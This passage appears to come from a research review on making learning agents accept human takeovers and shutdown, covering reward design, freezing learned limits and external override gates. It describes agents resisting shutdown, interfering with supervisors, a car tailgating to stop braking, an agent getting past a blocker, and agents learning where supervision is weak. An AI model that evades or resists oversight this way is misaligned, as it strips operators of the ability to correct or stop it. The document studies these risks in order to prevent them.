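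A stricter separation gives safety its own reward. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward can meet all five criteria of *corrigibility*, or willingness to accept correction, across a broad class of problems in which an agent can shut down or rewire itself. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the safety rewards rule out actions before the task reward counts. The theorem supports using limits rather than penalties for safety, since a large enough task reward can outweigh any fixed penalty, but it doesn't show that a single reward fails in any particular problem.

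*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) tests a different approach, transforming the agent's goal so that it accepts updates and shutdown. In a small gridworld, the transformed agent accepted shutdown, while agents trained in the usual ways did so less than 10% of the time. It did the task about as well as those agents when no updates were possible. The agent chose where to move and whether to accept a shutdown, so the test doesn't show what would happen if it also had to learn from corrections.

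### Learning less from each takeover

An agent can also learn from the correction while ignoring the takeover itself. Weighted regression does this in part, as does reinforcement learning that stores corrections as ordinary experience, such as HIL-SERL. Experiments show that both approaches can teach useful skills, but none tested whether the agent was indifferent to takeovers. Ignoring takeovers also discards the information in their timing, which RLIF uses to learn to avoid the situations that led to them.

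One compromise, used by Yin and colleagues, is to adjust the policy directly with predicted takeovers but keep them out of the reward and the value estimates. They argue that putting the prediction in the reward would change which policy is best and could make the robot avoid harmless positions that no operator had objected to. Setting the weight on the prediction to zero removes its influence on the policy. While the weight is positive, the robot still has a reason to prevent a takeover on the next step, including by interfering with the supervisor, but this reason doesn't spread to earlier steps.

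Iavorskaia and colleagues do use a reward penalty, but it is so small compared with the reward for success that their robot would give up very little to prevent a takeover. Neither compromise makes the agent indifferent to takeovers, but both limit how hard it would try to avoid supervision.

### Freezing the lessons before deployment

Engineers could learn a safety limit from takeovers during training and then fix it, so that later takeovers don't change the objective. An agent that continued with Q-learning would then meet Orseau and Armstrong's conditions for safe interruptibility on the combined task and safety objective. They also note that an agent is easy to interrupt safely once it has finished learning, and that the difficulty is in interrupting one that is still learning. Chirra and colleagues kept a learned cost fixed while training another robot, which shows that freezing a limit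 is feasible, but they did not test how the robot responded to interruptions. A frozen limit also can't include dangers that first appear on the road.

Even a policy that no longer learns can behave worse after a takeover. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) simulated drones whose policy keeps a memory of recent observations because the drones' sensors give an incomplete picture of other aircraft. During a takeover, the policy's proposed actions don't run, but its memory keeps updating with observations from someone else's manoeuvres. After the policy regained control, information about the task was harder to recover from its memory, and collisions became more likely.

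Conrad and colleagues tried three designs that give the policy information about the interruption. The best one cut collisions after interruptions by 74% and mission failures caused by interruptions by 69%, with no loss of performance in uninterrupted flights. The experiments simplified flight to steering at constant speed in a horizontal plane. If the policy continued to learn, information about when a takeover is happening could also create a problem, because it would make it easier for the policy to connect takeovers with their causes.

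### Keeping the gate out of reach

An agent that can't affect the gate can't disable it, whatever its reward. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents build shutdown and override mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning and that the agent can't tamper with.

The cars and robot arms in the takeover experiments already work roughly like this, since they control only their own movements. None of them locked a wheel, but they had no way to, so the results are little evidence of what they would do if they could.

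But an agent kept away from the switch can still influence the gate, because a human supervisor reacts to what the agent does. Bob's car stopped Adam from braking by driving too close. Saunders and colleagues' Road Runner agent likewise got past the Blocker without access to its code. An override outside the agent therefore prevents tampering, but the agent can still learn where supervision is weak.

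Newer systems that save human labour give learned components more control over when a person takes over. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, the robot decides when to ask for help using its own estimate of whether a person would object. In *UniIntervene++*, a learned scheduler decides when to ask, although the operator can still take over at any time as a last resort. That protection depends on the operator continuing to watch a robot that seldom asks for help.
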